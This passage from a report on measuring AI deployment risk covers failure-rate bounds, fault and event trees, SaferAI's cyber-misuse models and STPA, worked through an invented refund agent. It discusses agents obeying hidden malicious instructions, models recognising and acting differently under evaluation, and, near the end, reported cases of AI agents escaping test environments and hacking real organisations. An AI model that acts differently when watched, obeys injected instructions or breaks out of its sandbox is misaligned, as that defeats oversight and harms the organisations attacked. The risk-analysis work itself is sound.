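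Before each interaction, CENTRY calculates how likely each kind of response is. After the response, it calculates surprise as −ln of the probability it had assigned to the actual response, and revises its estimates of the hidden quantities. If a source's rating exceeds a limit, CENTRY intervenes, for example by cutting off an unreliable database.

Banerjee and Raju illustrate this with an assistant that answers clinicians' questions about medicines. CENTRY assigns a 96% probability to a cautious answer and 4% to a confident, unsourced one. The assistant gives the confident answer, so the surprise is −ln 0.04, or 3.2, which is above the alert level of 2.5. The revised estimate of the hidden value for data risk is a normal distribution with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The rating is the probability that this value is above zero, here 97.7%, which exceeds the limit of 30%.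 CENTRY therefore requires two approved sources to agree before the assistant may give another confident answer, and forecasts that the rating will fall to 2%.

Banerjee and Raju assumed the inputs to this example, including the bell curve and the effect of the intervention. They have not tested CENTRY on a large AI system or a benchmark. They prove several guarantees under demanding assumptions, such as that faults in the data, hardware and model leave distinguishable traces in behaviour.

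In the example, if 4% of answers are normally confident and unsourced, an assistant that behaves as expected will still trigger an alert on 4% of its answers, which would be 400 alerts a month at the refund agent's volume. The rating of 97.7% is the confidence that a hidden number is above zero, not a failure rate. The retailer would have to relate the hidden number to actual losses before comparing it with a tolerance of $2,000 a month.

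CENTRY could also miss the outdated return period from the earlier example. An agent that keeps paying refunds under the old rule behaves as it did before, so its behavior is not surprising, and the retailer's instructions do not belong to any of the three sources. Banerjee and Raju say that users could add more sources, but someone would first have to identify them.

### Conditions that invalidate an estimate

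The 3/n limit assumes a constant failure rate, but a software update may change that rate. If the developer updates the rented model every month, no version handles more than 10,000 requests, so a month without failures supports a limit no lower than 3 in 10,000. Combining the months gives a limit on the average failure rate across versions, but the newest version could be much worse than average. Waymo combines data from its software releases because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for a firm comparison. It uses a separate safety case, a written argument with evidence, to decide whether each release is safe enough.

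Failure rates can also change without a new model. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour often varied more during a single model's deployment than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' standing instructions may explain some of the variation.

When failures are correlated, a record provides less evidence than the same number of independent trials. Suppose refund requests come in groups of ten that share a product and a return rule, and the agent gets either all ten right or all ten wrong. Then 29,956 requests without a failure count as only about 2,996 independent trials, and the upper limit on the failure rate rises from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000. Zhang and Kang warn of the same problem with agents whose interactions depend on one another.

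Adversaries cause a different problem because they don't choose requests at random. If one wording in a million makes the agent pay a thief, random testing will almost certainly miss it. Once a thief finds that wording, the failure rate depends on how often the thief uses it. Jones and colleagues forecast misuse only by attackers who do not adapt to the model, so their forecasts do not cover this case.

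Finally, a model may behave differently when it is being tested. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts of its own work as tests or real use. It labelled as tests at least 98.9% of the transcripts from conventional tests and 5.4% of those from real use. In tests of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, against 0.018% in real use. In replayed conversations, the rate of such mentions was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real use. The retailer would therefore get a more reliable estimate from real past requests, with the names removed, than from invented customers.

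## Scenario models that put numbers on losses

A leak-free record puts an upper limit on how often the refund agent leaks customer data, but it does not show how a leak would happen or what it would cost. A scenario model splits a possible harm into steps, then assigns a probability to each step and a cost to the outcome. Nuclear engineers and aircraft makers have used such models for decades, and banks and insurers use a simpler kind for operational losses. Since 2025 several research groups have adapted them to AI.

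### Fault trees and event trees

A fault tree starts with the harm and works backwards to its causes, using logic gates to show how they combine. An event at an OR gate occurs if any one of its causes does, while an event at an AND gate requires all of them. If two causes are independent and have probabilities p and q, the probability of the event is p × q at an AND gate and 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q) at an OR gate. The OR result is close to p + q when both probabilities are small.

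In the refund example, whose figures are again all invented, another customer's address can get into a draft reply in two ways. The look-up tool may return the wrong account, or a hidden instruction may make the agent fetch the address. Each happens once in 60,000 requests, so the OR gate gives about 1 in 30,000. The address leaks only if the filter on outgoing replies misses it, which happens 1 time in 20. The AND gate then gives 1 in 600,000, or one leak in five years at 120,000 requests a year.

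That matches the retailer's earlier guess, but someone can now check the assumptions behind it, starting with the assumption that the look-up tool and the filter fail independently. Suppose the filter takes the customer's address from the record that the tool returned. Whenever the tool returns the wrong account, the filter will pass the wrong address, which engineers call a common-cause failure, and the expected number of leaks rises from 0.2 to 2.1 a year.

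An event tree traces the possible outcomes of a triggering event. Here the trigger is a refund request that contains a malicious instruction.

| Step | Probability | Requests a year |
|---|---|---|
| The retailer receives a request | – | 120,000 |
| The request contains a malicious instruction | 0.001 | 120 |
| The agent obeys the instruction | 0.05 | 6 |
| An automatic check misses the payment | 0.2 | 1.2 |

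In the other branches, no money is lost because the agent ignores 114 of the instructions and the check stops 4.8 payments. If the agent has no payment limit and each loss costs $5,000, the expected loss is $6,000 a year. The retailer can use the tree to compare controls. Halving the check's miss rate would cut the expected loss to $3,000 a year. A $200 limit on payments would cut it to $240, unless thieves responded by filing more claims.

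Probabilistic risk assessment combines event trees, which lay out the sequences that could follow a trigger, with fault trees, which supply the probabilities at the branches. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces its first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975. Until the 1960s, American regulators argued that physical barriers would contain even the worst reactor accident. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, by the nonprofit SaferAI, experts recognised in 1966 that a meltdown could breach those barriers. Regulators then needed numbers to show that a meltdown was sufficiently unlikely.

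The US limit for catastrophic aircraft failures is one in a billion flight hours. Proving that by testing alone would take about three billion flight hours without a failure, so aircraft makers use fault trees to combine the measured failure rates of components. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 flight hours, both fail in the same hour once in 10 billion flight hours.

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that engineers can divide a power grid into transformers and breakers with known failure rates, but can't do the same with a neural network. The refund agent's event tree therefore treats the whole model as a single component that obeys 5% of malicious instructions. Because thieves adapt, that 5% is also less stable than a breaker's failure rate.

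### Frequency, severity and bad years

The retailer can learn little from an expected loss of $6,000 about how bad a single year could be. Banks and insurers estimate this with two probability distributions, one for the number of losses in a year and one for the size of each loss. FAIR, a widely used method for cyber risk, has the same structure and splits the frequency of losses into how often attackers try and how often they succeed.

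If losses occur independently at an average rate of λ a year, the number in a given year follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k losses is e^(−λ)λ^k/k!. With λ = 1.2, the retailer has a 30% chance of no loss, 36% of one, 22% of two and 9% of three. The remaining 3.4%, or about one year in 30, is the chance of four or more losses, which would cost at least $20,000.

These figures treat every input as exact. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value for each uncertain input, simulates one year, records the total loss, and repeats this thousands of times. The sorted totals show how often the loss exceeds any given amount. The table shows how two changes affect the risk of a bad year while the average stays at 1.2 losses. Both effects can be calculated exactly, but a simulation can handle many such changes at once.

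| Assumption | Chance of four or more losses in a year |
|---|---|
| All inputs are exact and losses are independent | 3.4% |
| The check's miss rate is equally likely to be 5% or 35% | 8.1% |
| Thieves repeat every successful attack, so losses come four at a time | 25.9% |

The size of each loss matters just as much. Suppose nine losses in ten are $1,000 and the tenth is $41,000, which keeps the average at $5,000. The chance of losing $40,000 or more in a year rises from about 1 in 27,000 to 11%. A retailer that looked only at expected losses would miss this increase.

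With 10,000 simulated years, the 3.4% figure would typically come out within about 0.4 percentage points of its true value. Simulating more years shrinks that error but does not correct a wrong input. Large banks had this problem when the Basel Committee's 2004 rules let them use such models to set their capital. They had to estimate a loss so large that only one year in 1,000 would exceed it, usually from a decade or so of records. In 2017 the Committee decided to replace the models with a standard formula because the models had become too complex and their results were too hard to compare. The retailer's task is easier if it only wants to estimate losses in a 1-in-30 bad year.

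### SaferAI's six steps

The most detailed published method for AI comes from SaferAI and estimates how much more harm people could do with AI than without it. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the method's six steps and illustrates them mainly with cyberattacks.

Analysts first list types of attacker, target and attack, then choose the combinations that are plausible and could cause serious harm. The lists for cyberattacks gave 560 combinations, far too many to model. The second step turns each chosen scenario into a formula:

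annual loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

Counting attackers separately from attempts per attacker helps because AI could draw in new criminals or let existing ones work faster. The retailer's 120 malicious requests, for example, might come from 40 thieves who each try three times. The analysts split the probability of success into stages, but stop adding stages when more detail would add more error than it removes.

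In the third step, the researchers estimate each factor for attackers who do not use AI, and a specialist reviews the estimates. To test this review, they falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to one specialist, along with the supporting reasons. He objected to all three, which is encouraging, though the test involved only one reviewer.

The fourth step is to choose key risk indicators that show how capable an AI model is. Murray and colleagues use benchmarks because they are cheap to run on each new model.

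In the fifth step, experts link the benchmarks to the formula by answering questions such as "If this is the hardest task the AI can solve, how likely is the attack to succeed?" For each factor and level of difficulty, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between them. They discuss their answers as a group and then estimate again. This procedure is a variant of the Delphi method, which RAND developed in the 1950s to collect expert judgments in rounds.

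Finally, the analysts fit a probability curve to each estimate and run a Monte Carlo simulation. For amounts such as dollars, they use a curve whose mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest)/6. If the retailer's fraud specialist estimated a loss between $1,000 and $17,000, with $3,000 most likely, the mean would be $5,000, as in the event tree. Each run takes all its values from a single expert. This keeps a pessimist's high estimates together, so the results reflect the disagreement between experts.

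### Nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks

SaferAI and its collaborators applied the method in a companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025). They built nine scenarios, ranging from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. They invited 43 cybersecurity specialists to act as estimators, and nine accepted.

The nine specialists estimated only one scenario, in which criminals attack small companies with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Each specialist had to make 50 sets of estimates, and the work took eight weeks and cost about $10,000. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model from 2025, play five different security experts. A human specialist then checked its answers for implausible values.

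Without AI, the ransomware scenario has 10 criminal groups that each make 200 attempts a year, succeed 6.4% of the time and cause about $0.8 million of damage per success. Multiplying these figures gives $102 million a year. To check part of this estimate against outside data, the researchers scaled their figures up to all comparable criminals, which implied about $600 million a year in ransom payments. The analytics company Chainalysis counted $813 million in 2024. The comparison supports the rough size of the baseline but gives no evidence about the effect of AI.

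The table gives the simulated annual damage for the same scenario with AI, using the language model's estimates.

| AI available to the attackers | 5th percentile | Most likely value | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of late 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| A model that solves the hardest benchmark tasks used | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

For the models of late 2025, the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely value almost equals the baseline of $102 million, which is a product of single figures. The simulated results have a long upper tail that pulls their average well above the most likely value, so AI may still have made a difference.

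The estimated risk rose with late-2025 AI in seven of the nine scenarios and fell in the other two. It fell partly because the language model predicted that AI tools would hinder highly skilled attackers. It also fell because the model's ranges were often narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline ranges, a flaw that lowers the mean even if the most likely value stays the same. If the fraud specialist's range shrank from $1,000–$17,000 to $1,000–$5,000, the mean loss would fall from $5,000 to $3,000 with no change in the most likely loss.

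Both the specialists and the language model estimated the ransomware scenario, so the researchers could compare them. Their probabilities differed by only 6% on average. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the language model's estimates were up to 70% lower. The specialists also predicted much larger increases in total damage, in some cases more than ten times as large as the model's. The totals for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact figures for decisions.

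### How good language models are as estimators

A company is unlikely to spend eight weeks and $10,000 on every scenario, so how widely the method can be used depends largely on whether language models can replace the experts. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested this with panels of five simulated experts.

One comparison of simulated and human panels used an earlier SaferAI study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), in which specialists estimated the chance that attackers would succeed in creating malware. The chance was 25% without AI, and the specialists put it at 30–35% with the models of the time and at 40–65% with a model that could solve a whole security benchmark. Two human panels took part, and their answers differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. A panel simulated with GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from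 2025, came within 5 points of the human panel that gave the higher estimates, but this is weak evidence of accuracy because the two human panels disagreed.

Lorenz and Fritz therefore also used questions with known answers. They hid one AI agent's score on a security benchmark and asked a simulated panel of experts to estimate it from the other scores. With GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the correlation between estimates and true scores was 0.91 to 0.98, and the average error was about 5 percentage points. But the ranges the panel called plausible contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. Ranges that are too narrow are a serious fault in a Monte Carlo simulation because they make bad years look rarer than they are. Estimating a missing score from similar ones is also easier than estimating the damage from an attack that has never happened.

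Simulated panels are easier to correct than human panels, which have to be called back to answer a reworded question. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the ransomware study, both of their simulated panels gave ransom figures that were too low. The written reasoning showed that most of the simulated experts had multiplied the average payment of $550,000 by 30%, the share of victims who pay, although the question concerned only those who pay. Rewording the question closed most of the gap.

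### Bands, scores and coloured matrices

Some methods use broad probability bands instead of exact probabilities. In the method by Wisakanto and colleagues, each band typically spans a factor of ten. Assessors work through a list of the system's capabilities, its knowledge and the tools it can use, and trace how each could lead to harm. They estimate the chance of harm by multiplying the probabilities that a capability exists, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. A ten-level matrix then combines the likelihood band with a severity level, which ranges from marginal to globally catastrophic.

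Bands make the uncertainty visible, but it still accumulates when probabilities are multiplied. If assessors know each of the three probabilities only to within a factor of ten, they may know the product only to within a factor of 1,000. Bands can also mislead when estimates are near a boundary. If the boundary were one leak in ten years, estimates of one in nine years and one in eleven would fall in different bands.

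A matrix can also introduce error by rating a smaller risk above a larger one, as Louis Anthony Cox, a risk analyst, showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Suppose the retailer scores frequency as 1 for less than one event a year and cost as 1 for less than $100 per event, adding a point to either score for each tenfold increase. Many companies would then multiply the two scores.

| Risk | Events a year (score) | Cost per event (score) | Product of scores | Expected annual loss |
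|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments after malicious instructions | 1.2 (2) | $5,000 (3) | 6 | $6,000 |
| Leaks of customer data | 0.2 (1) | $600,000 (5) | 5 | $120,000 |
| Other wrong refunds | 240 (4) | $60 (1) | 4 | $14,400 |

The smallest expected loss gets the highest score. Each point on these scales stands for a factor of ten, so the retailer should add the scores, as one adds logarithms to multiply numbers. Leaks would then score 6 and the other two risks 5 each.

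A risk matrix's colours can also rank a smaller expected loss above a larger one. Say a matrix counts a probability above 50% and a loss above $500,000 as high, and colours a risk green if neither is high and amber if one is. A 40% chance of losing $350,000 is green, with an expected loss of $140,000. A 10% chance of losing $650,000 is amber, although its expected loss is $65,000. Cox found that matrices can do worse than random choice when frequent events tend to be mild and rare ones severe, which is the usual pattern in operational losses.

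CORTEX, a 2025 scoring scheme for AI systems, draws on more than 1,200 cases from a public database of AI incidents and sorts failures into 29 groups. It multiplies likelihood by impact, adjusts the result for regulation, technical exposure and the setting of use, and runs a Monte Carlo simulation to produce a composite score. The groups could help the retailer notice a kind of failure it had overlooked. But the score has no unit, so the retailer can't compare it with a tolerance of $2,000 a month. The database also doesn't record how much the systems were used, so its incident counts can't serve as failure rates.

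### False precision and checkable numbers

Critics of scenario models object that a figure such as $103 million looks like a measurement but is largely a chain of opinions. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, share much of this concern, even though several of them also helped develop SaferAI's method. They warn that a detailed model built on thin data can seem more accurate than it is. A model with ten factors has 45 pairs that might be correlated, yet most current models treat all factors as independent. Analysts also model only some of the possible scenarios, so their total is better read as a lower bound on the risk and is a poor basis for declaring a system safe. Using language models to estimate the risks of language models is also circular, since the estimator may share the blind spots of the system under review.

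A reader of SaferAI's account went further and argued that experts should estimate the total damage directly. Profitable attacks attract more attackers, and heavy losses push companies to improve their defences. An expert can allow for these effects, which a fixed multiplication leaves out. The reader added that the model hides disagreement when experts agree on every narrow question but not on the total. SaferAI replied that its experts found narrow questions easier, and that a single total would not show which step to defend. SaferAI has not yet compared the two approaches, so neither side can show that its estimates are more accurate.

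The main argument for stating numbers is that people can check and correct them. Murray and colleagues note that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise appears, its inputs need review, whereas a forecast of "significant" damage is hard to refute. Their organisation's main example is the Reactor Safety Study. Its probabilities drew heavy criticism, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission partly rejected them in 1979. But the study had also found that seemingly minor failures contributed more to the risk than the dramatic ones regulators had focused on. Also in 1979, a series of minor failures led to a partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania.

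The study's probabilities matched later experience less well. The study estimated the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year. By 2011 the world's power reactors had run for roughly 14,000 reactor-years and had three major meltdown accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, or about one per 4,700 reactor-years. If the estimate had applied to every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 3%. The comparison is rough because the study had analysed two American reactors, and Chernobyl's design was very different.

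Scenario models of AI risk have no comparable record yet. SaferAI has not tested its cyber estimates against incident data. Few others have published models to compare with them, according to GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, which presents a model for self-spreading malware. Testing will stay difficult while attackers, defences and AI keep changing at the same time. Murray and colleagues suggest predicting the results of controlled experiments, for example how much better people perform a security task with AI than without it.

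The retailer can test its own model much sooner, because the events in the earlier branches of its event tree happen more often than the losses. According to the tree, the automatic check should stop 4.8 payments a year, or about one every two and a half months. If the check stops 12 in the first three months, the retailer knows that attacks are more common or more successful than it assumed, possibly before it has lost any money. The retailer can also send 1,000 malicious requests to a copy of the agent with a simulated payment tool, and replace its guess of 5% with a measured rate.

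## Hazard analysis of the control structure (STPA)

An event tree can quantify the risk only of sequences that somebody has thought of. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a procedure for finding more such sequences. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed it in the 2000s for complex systems that rely on software. Analysts start from the harms they want to prevent, then examine every command that one part of the system can give another.

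### Accidents in which no part fails

In the STPA Handbook, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that accidents can come from unsafe interactions among parts that all work as designed. One of their examples is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft. Its software had to shut down the engines as soon as sensors on the legs detected a landing. Unfolding the legs was known to produce false signals, but nobody had put this in the software's requirements, so the software responded to a false signal and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

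The refund agent, whose details and figures are again invented, could cause a loss in the same way. Suppose an employee approves a refund at noon, but the order record doesn't show it until an overnight update. When the customer writes again that afternoon, the agent finds no refund on the record and issues a second one. The retailer has paid twice, although the employee, the agent and the record all worked as the retailer intended. Testing each part separately would not have revealed the problem.

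STPA assigns no probabilities to such events. Leveson and Thomas argue that only random failures have probabilities, and that failures of software and people are not random. A valve may break at random at a rate that engineers can measure, whereas the order record is out of date every afternoon. This argument does not fully hold for the refund agent, because customers' requests vary and the retailer can measure how often the agent gets them wrong. A more practical reason to leave out probabilities is that STPA is a worst-case method. An analyst who assumes that a sequence is unlikely, or that a safeguard will catch it, may drop it from the list before anyone has checked it.

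### The four steps on the refund agent

The analysis starts with losses, which can be anything that people with a stake in the system want to avoid. The retailer wants to avoid paying money it doesn't owe, while customers want their data kept private and their refunds paid. The analyst then lists the hazards, which in STPA are states of the whole system that would lead to a loss under the worst conditions. Three are enough here:

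- H1: The system pays out more than the retailer owes.
- H2: The system discloses one customer's data to someone else.
- H3: The system leaves a customer without a refund that the retailer owes.

"The model misreads the order" does not belong on this list of hazards because it is a cause inside one part of the system, and naming it this early could lead the analyst to overlook other causes. Leveson and Thomas recommend no more than about seven to ten hazards. The analyst inverts each hazard to get a constraint, such as "the system must not pay out more than the retailer owes". The analyst also writes constraints for when prevention fails. For example, the retailer must be able to detect an overpayment and try to recover it.

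The second step is to draw the control structure, which shows who can give commands to whom and what information comes back.

| Controller | Commands | Information received |
|---|---|---|
| Human reviewer | Pay or refuse a request that the agent handed over | The request and the order record |
| Refund agent | Pay a refund; hand over a request | The customer's message, the order record and the payment tool's confirmation |
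| Payment tool | Send money to a card | The card network's response |

The customer provides information and receives money, but is not a controller. Leveson and Thomas distinguish having authority over someone from being able to trigger a response. A pilot who declares an emergency makes air traffic control react, but does not command it. A customer's attack with instructions hidden in a complaint works because the model treats information as a command. The control structure also shows where feedback is missing or late. The reviewer never sees the refunds that the agent pays on its own, and the agent learns about the reviewer's refunds a day late.

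In the third step, the analyst looks for unsafe control actions, which are cases where a command, or its absence, would lead to a hazard. A controller can withhold a command, give it when it is unsafe, give it at the wrong time, or stop it too soon or too late. The table applies these four types to the command "pay refund".

| Type | Unsafe control action | Hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Withheld | The agent tells a customer that an owed refund is on its way, but does not pay it | H3 |
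| Given | The agent pays when a reviewer has already refunded the order | H1 |
| Wrong time or order | The agent pays before the warehouse has confirmed that the item came back | H1 |
| Wrong duration | The agent refunds a three-item return one item at a time and stops after two | H3 |

A single payment has no duration, so the last type applies only when the agent makes a series of payments. Every entry must state the circumstances, because paying refunds is the agent's job and is usually safe. The analyst keeps an entry even when a safeguard already exists. For example, if the retailer limits unaided payments to $200, the analyst still lists payments made too early, since many will be below the limit.

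The final step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe control action might occur. A controller may break down, follow a flawed rule, receive an unsafe command or have a false picture of the situation. In the duplicate refund example, the agent has a false picture because the order record is out of date. To cover security, analysts can ask whether an adversary could cause the same problem, as a dishonest customer could by writing twice on purpose. A correct command can also be transmitted or carried out incorrectly, for example if the payment tool executes it twice.

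These scenarios lead to constraints that the retailer can build into its systems. The reviewer's software must update the order record before it sends money, and the payment tool must reject any payment that would bring the total refunded above the price of the order. The second rule works however bad the model is. But repeating the analysis with that rule in place shows that a customer who returns one item from a large order could still receive two refunds for it, because together they may not exceed the order's price. The tool therefore has to track each item separately.

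### Enforceable rules for tool use

The payment rule is effective because the tool enforces it, whatever the model outputs. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning STPA results into rules of this kind for agents with a narrow task. Its example is an agent that resolves calendar conflicts. The agent moves a work meeting to make room for the user's medical appointment, then reveals the reason for the appointment in an email to a colleague.

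They derive two kinds of rule from this hazard and others. One restricts data flow, so that no email may contain information its recipient should not see. The other fixes the order of tool calls, so that after every change to an event the agent must email each attendee once. A separate program would check each tool call before it runs and treat it in one of four ways, shown here for the refund agent.

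| Treatment | Possible rule for the refund agent |
|---|---|
| Block | Data from one customer's account may not enter a reply to another |
| Require | The agent must send one confirmation after each payment |
| Allow | Payments of up to $200 to the original card need no approval |
| Ask a person | Payments to any other card wait for a reviewer |

To apply such rules, the program needs information about which data are private and what each tool can do. Doshi and colleagues propose extending the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, to require labels on every tool for its capabilities, the confidentiality of its data and the trustworthiness of its output.

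The researchers tested their proposal on a model of the system written in Alloy, a language based on formal logic. Alloy's analyser searched every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. It quickly found leaks without the rules but none with them, and the modelled agent could still reschedule an event and notify the participants under the rules. No real agent has run under the rules, and the program that would enforce them has yet to be built, so the work does not show how many useful actions they would block or how often they would interrupt people for approval.

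A rule that blocks every forbidden call needs no error budget, unlike the statistical limits on tool calls described earlier. However, its guarantee depends on correct labels. If the look-up tool wrongly labels an address as public, the program will let it through. Rules about data and the order of calls also can't establish that a customer deserves a refund. If a customer lies about a damaged coat, the agent can follow every rule and still pay a refund that isn't due.

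### Failure mode and effects analysis

An older method, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), starts with the parts of a system or the steps of a process and works upwards. *Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual procedure. For each part or step, analysts list its functions and the ways each could fail. They score the severity of the effect, the likelihood of the cause and the difficulty of detecting the failure, each from 1 to 10. They multiply the three scores to get a risk priority number and deal with the failures with the highest numbers first.

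The retailer might give a leak 10 for severity, 1 for likelihood and 8 for detection, which multiply to a risk priority number of 80. A refund for the wrong item might score 3, 6 and 5, which ranks it higher, at 90. This ranking, like the risk matrix's, reverses the order in the earlier estimates, where leaks cost the retailer an average of $120,000 a year and ordinary wrong refunds $14,400.

The detection scale is also easy to get backwards. A high score has to mean that a failure is hard to detect, but *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) prints the scale the other way round. On that scale, a failure that existing checks nearly always catch would rank above an equally severe and likely failure that they nearly always miss.

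FMEA suits failures that begin in one part of the system, such as a payment tool that stops responding. An analyst using FMEA could easily miss the duplicate refund, because no part has failed.

### Whether STPA finds more hazards

Rismani and colleagues applied both methods to AI that generates images from text, at three stages of its development and use. They drew on workshops with 15 artists and interviews with eight people who had worked on such models. Each of the six analyses took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours.

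| Stage | Failure modes from FMEA | Unsafe control actions from STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with filters | 14 | 16 |
| Use by an artist | 11 | 9 |

Both methods produced 47 entries in total, but of different kinds. The researchers noticed with both methods that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, which often originate in marginalised groups. Only STPA revealed problems between teams, such as one team sending its filtering requirements too late for another to use them. The study was a proof of concept. The lists were incomplete, and nobody checked them against failures that later occurred.

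Leveson and Thomas claim that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. They add that in some cases only STPA found the cause of a real accident that the analysts had not been told about. Such blind tests would be better evidence than counts of hazards, but the introduction to their handbook gives no figures for them.

Sulaman and colleagues found a more even result when they applied both methods to a system that brakes a car to avoid a collision. STPA identified 22 hazards and FMEA 21. In their detailed matching, 11 of the STPA hazards and eight of the FMEA hazards had no counterpart in the other analysis. (Their summary diagram gives nine instead of 11, apparently because two STPA hazards each matched two from the FMEA.) STPA gave more detailed causes, especially for communication errors.

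*A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques* (Abdulkhaleq and Wagner, 2015) reports an experiment with 21 students who had little experience of safety analysis. Working in three groups, they analysed train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision-warning system, using a different method for each.

| Method | Average share of safety requirements | Average time |
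|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 33% | 94 minutes |
| Fault trees | 23% | 88 minutes |

The shares total 100%, which suggests that the researchers counted a requirement again for each method that produced it. If so, the shares measure how much each method produced, not how much it missed. Each average also comes from only three lists, one per group. Still, the experiment supports the view that beginners get more out of STPA and contradicts the claim that STPA is cheaper.

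Lack of time is a serious obstacle to using STPA at companies that change their products every few weeks. For *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm*, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2022) interviewed 30 practitioners at six companies about using STPA and FMEA on machine-learning products. The interviews suggested that both methods could add useful structure to the practitioners' work but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

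The results also depend on how the analyst draws the system. If the retailer's analyst forgot that reviewers can also pay refunds, the analysis would miss the duplicate payment. *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) compared ordinary STPA with DeepSTPA, which models the development process and the functions of the machine-learning component in more detail. DeepSTPA revealed hazards that ordinary STPA had missed, but took longer. None of these comparisons had independent teams apply STPA to the same system, so they can't show how closely two analysts would agree.

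### Language models as analysts

Language models can quickly do much of the listing that STPA requires. In *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design*, Hong, Timperley and Kästner (2025) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. They identified 20 groups of stakeholders, 145 losses and 1,159 hazards. Generating the hazards took a few minutes and cost less than $2. The model then helped merge the hazards into 50, with people supervising.

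The researchers say they would not have anticipated one of the hazards, that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas. Other hazards were less useful. "System lacks a centralized dashboard", for example, describes a missing feature rather than a dangerous state, so it assumes a solution before anyone has considered alternatives. Even the merged list is at least five times as long as Leveson and Thomas recommend. Much of the work therefore shifts from finding hazards to sorting them, and Hong and colleagues still relied on people to judge which ones mattered. Their paper illustrates the approach with one example and does not compare the output with an expert's analysis.

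*An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that language models completed STPA tasks with high accuracy. The team tested its software on analyses built by engineers and researchers. Reproducing an existing analysis would not show that a model can find hazards the original analysts missed.

*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) applies STPA to the authors' own language-model tool. It warns that such tools can cite safety standards that do not exist, write constraints too vague to test, and leave no record of which prompt produced which result. The tool creates an entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe control action, and the model must either fill it in or explain why it does not apply. This prevents skipped combinations, but the model also writes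 the list of controllers and commands, so anything missing from that list gets no entry.

The choice of model made a large difference. Tetteh and colleagues had the tool analyse its own design and counted how many of 29 principles for such tools appeared in the result. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4 together recovered 26, while a weaker pair recovered 15. An earlier test had seemed to show a jump to full coverage, but the jump disappeared when they repeated the test with fixed settings.

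Matching the entries in different models' analyses by shared words gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching them by meaning. Any count of the hazards that one analysis found and another missed, including those in the comparisons of STPA with FMEA, therefore depends heavily on the criterion for treating two hazards as the same.

### From a list of hazards to a tolerable risk

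After the retailer has built its new constraints, it cannot use STPA to judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable. That judgment requires an estimate of how often each harm will still occur, and STPA has no step for making one. The retailer can rank its losses by importance, with a leak above an overpayment. But a payment made before the warehouse confirms a return stays on the list of unsafe control actions whether it happens once a year or 50 times a day.

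The retailer can use the analysis to choose a key risk indicator: the number of early payments, found by comparing the time of each payment with the warehouse's records. If none of a month's 10,000 payments came too early, the 3/n limit would put the loss at no more than about $180 a month, even if every early payment were a wrong refund of $60. The retailer can compare this figure with its tolerance of $2,000.

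## Published practices for detecting and handling AI incidents

An indicator such as the number of early payments protects the retailer only if somebody acts when it rises. In October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which describes ten voluntary practices for preventing and handling AI incidents. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision, but the agencies say they may also apply to companies that deploy such agents.

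In July 2026, OpenAI agents under evaluation broke into Hugging Face. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that Anthropic, Google and Meta also said their models had escaped from test environments and hacked real organisations that summer.

### What counts as an incident

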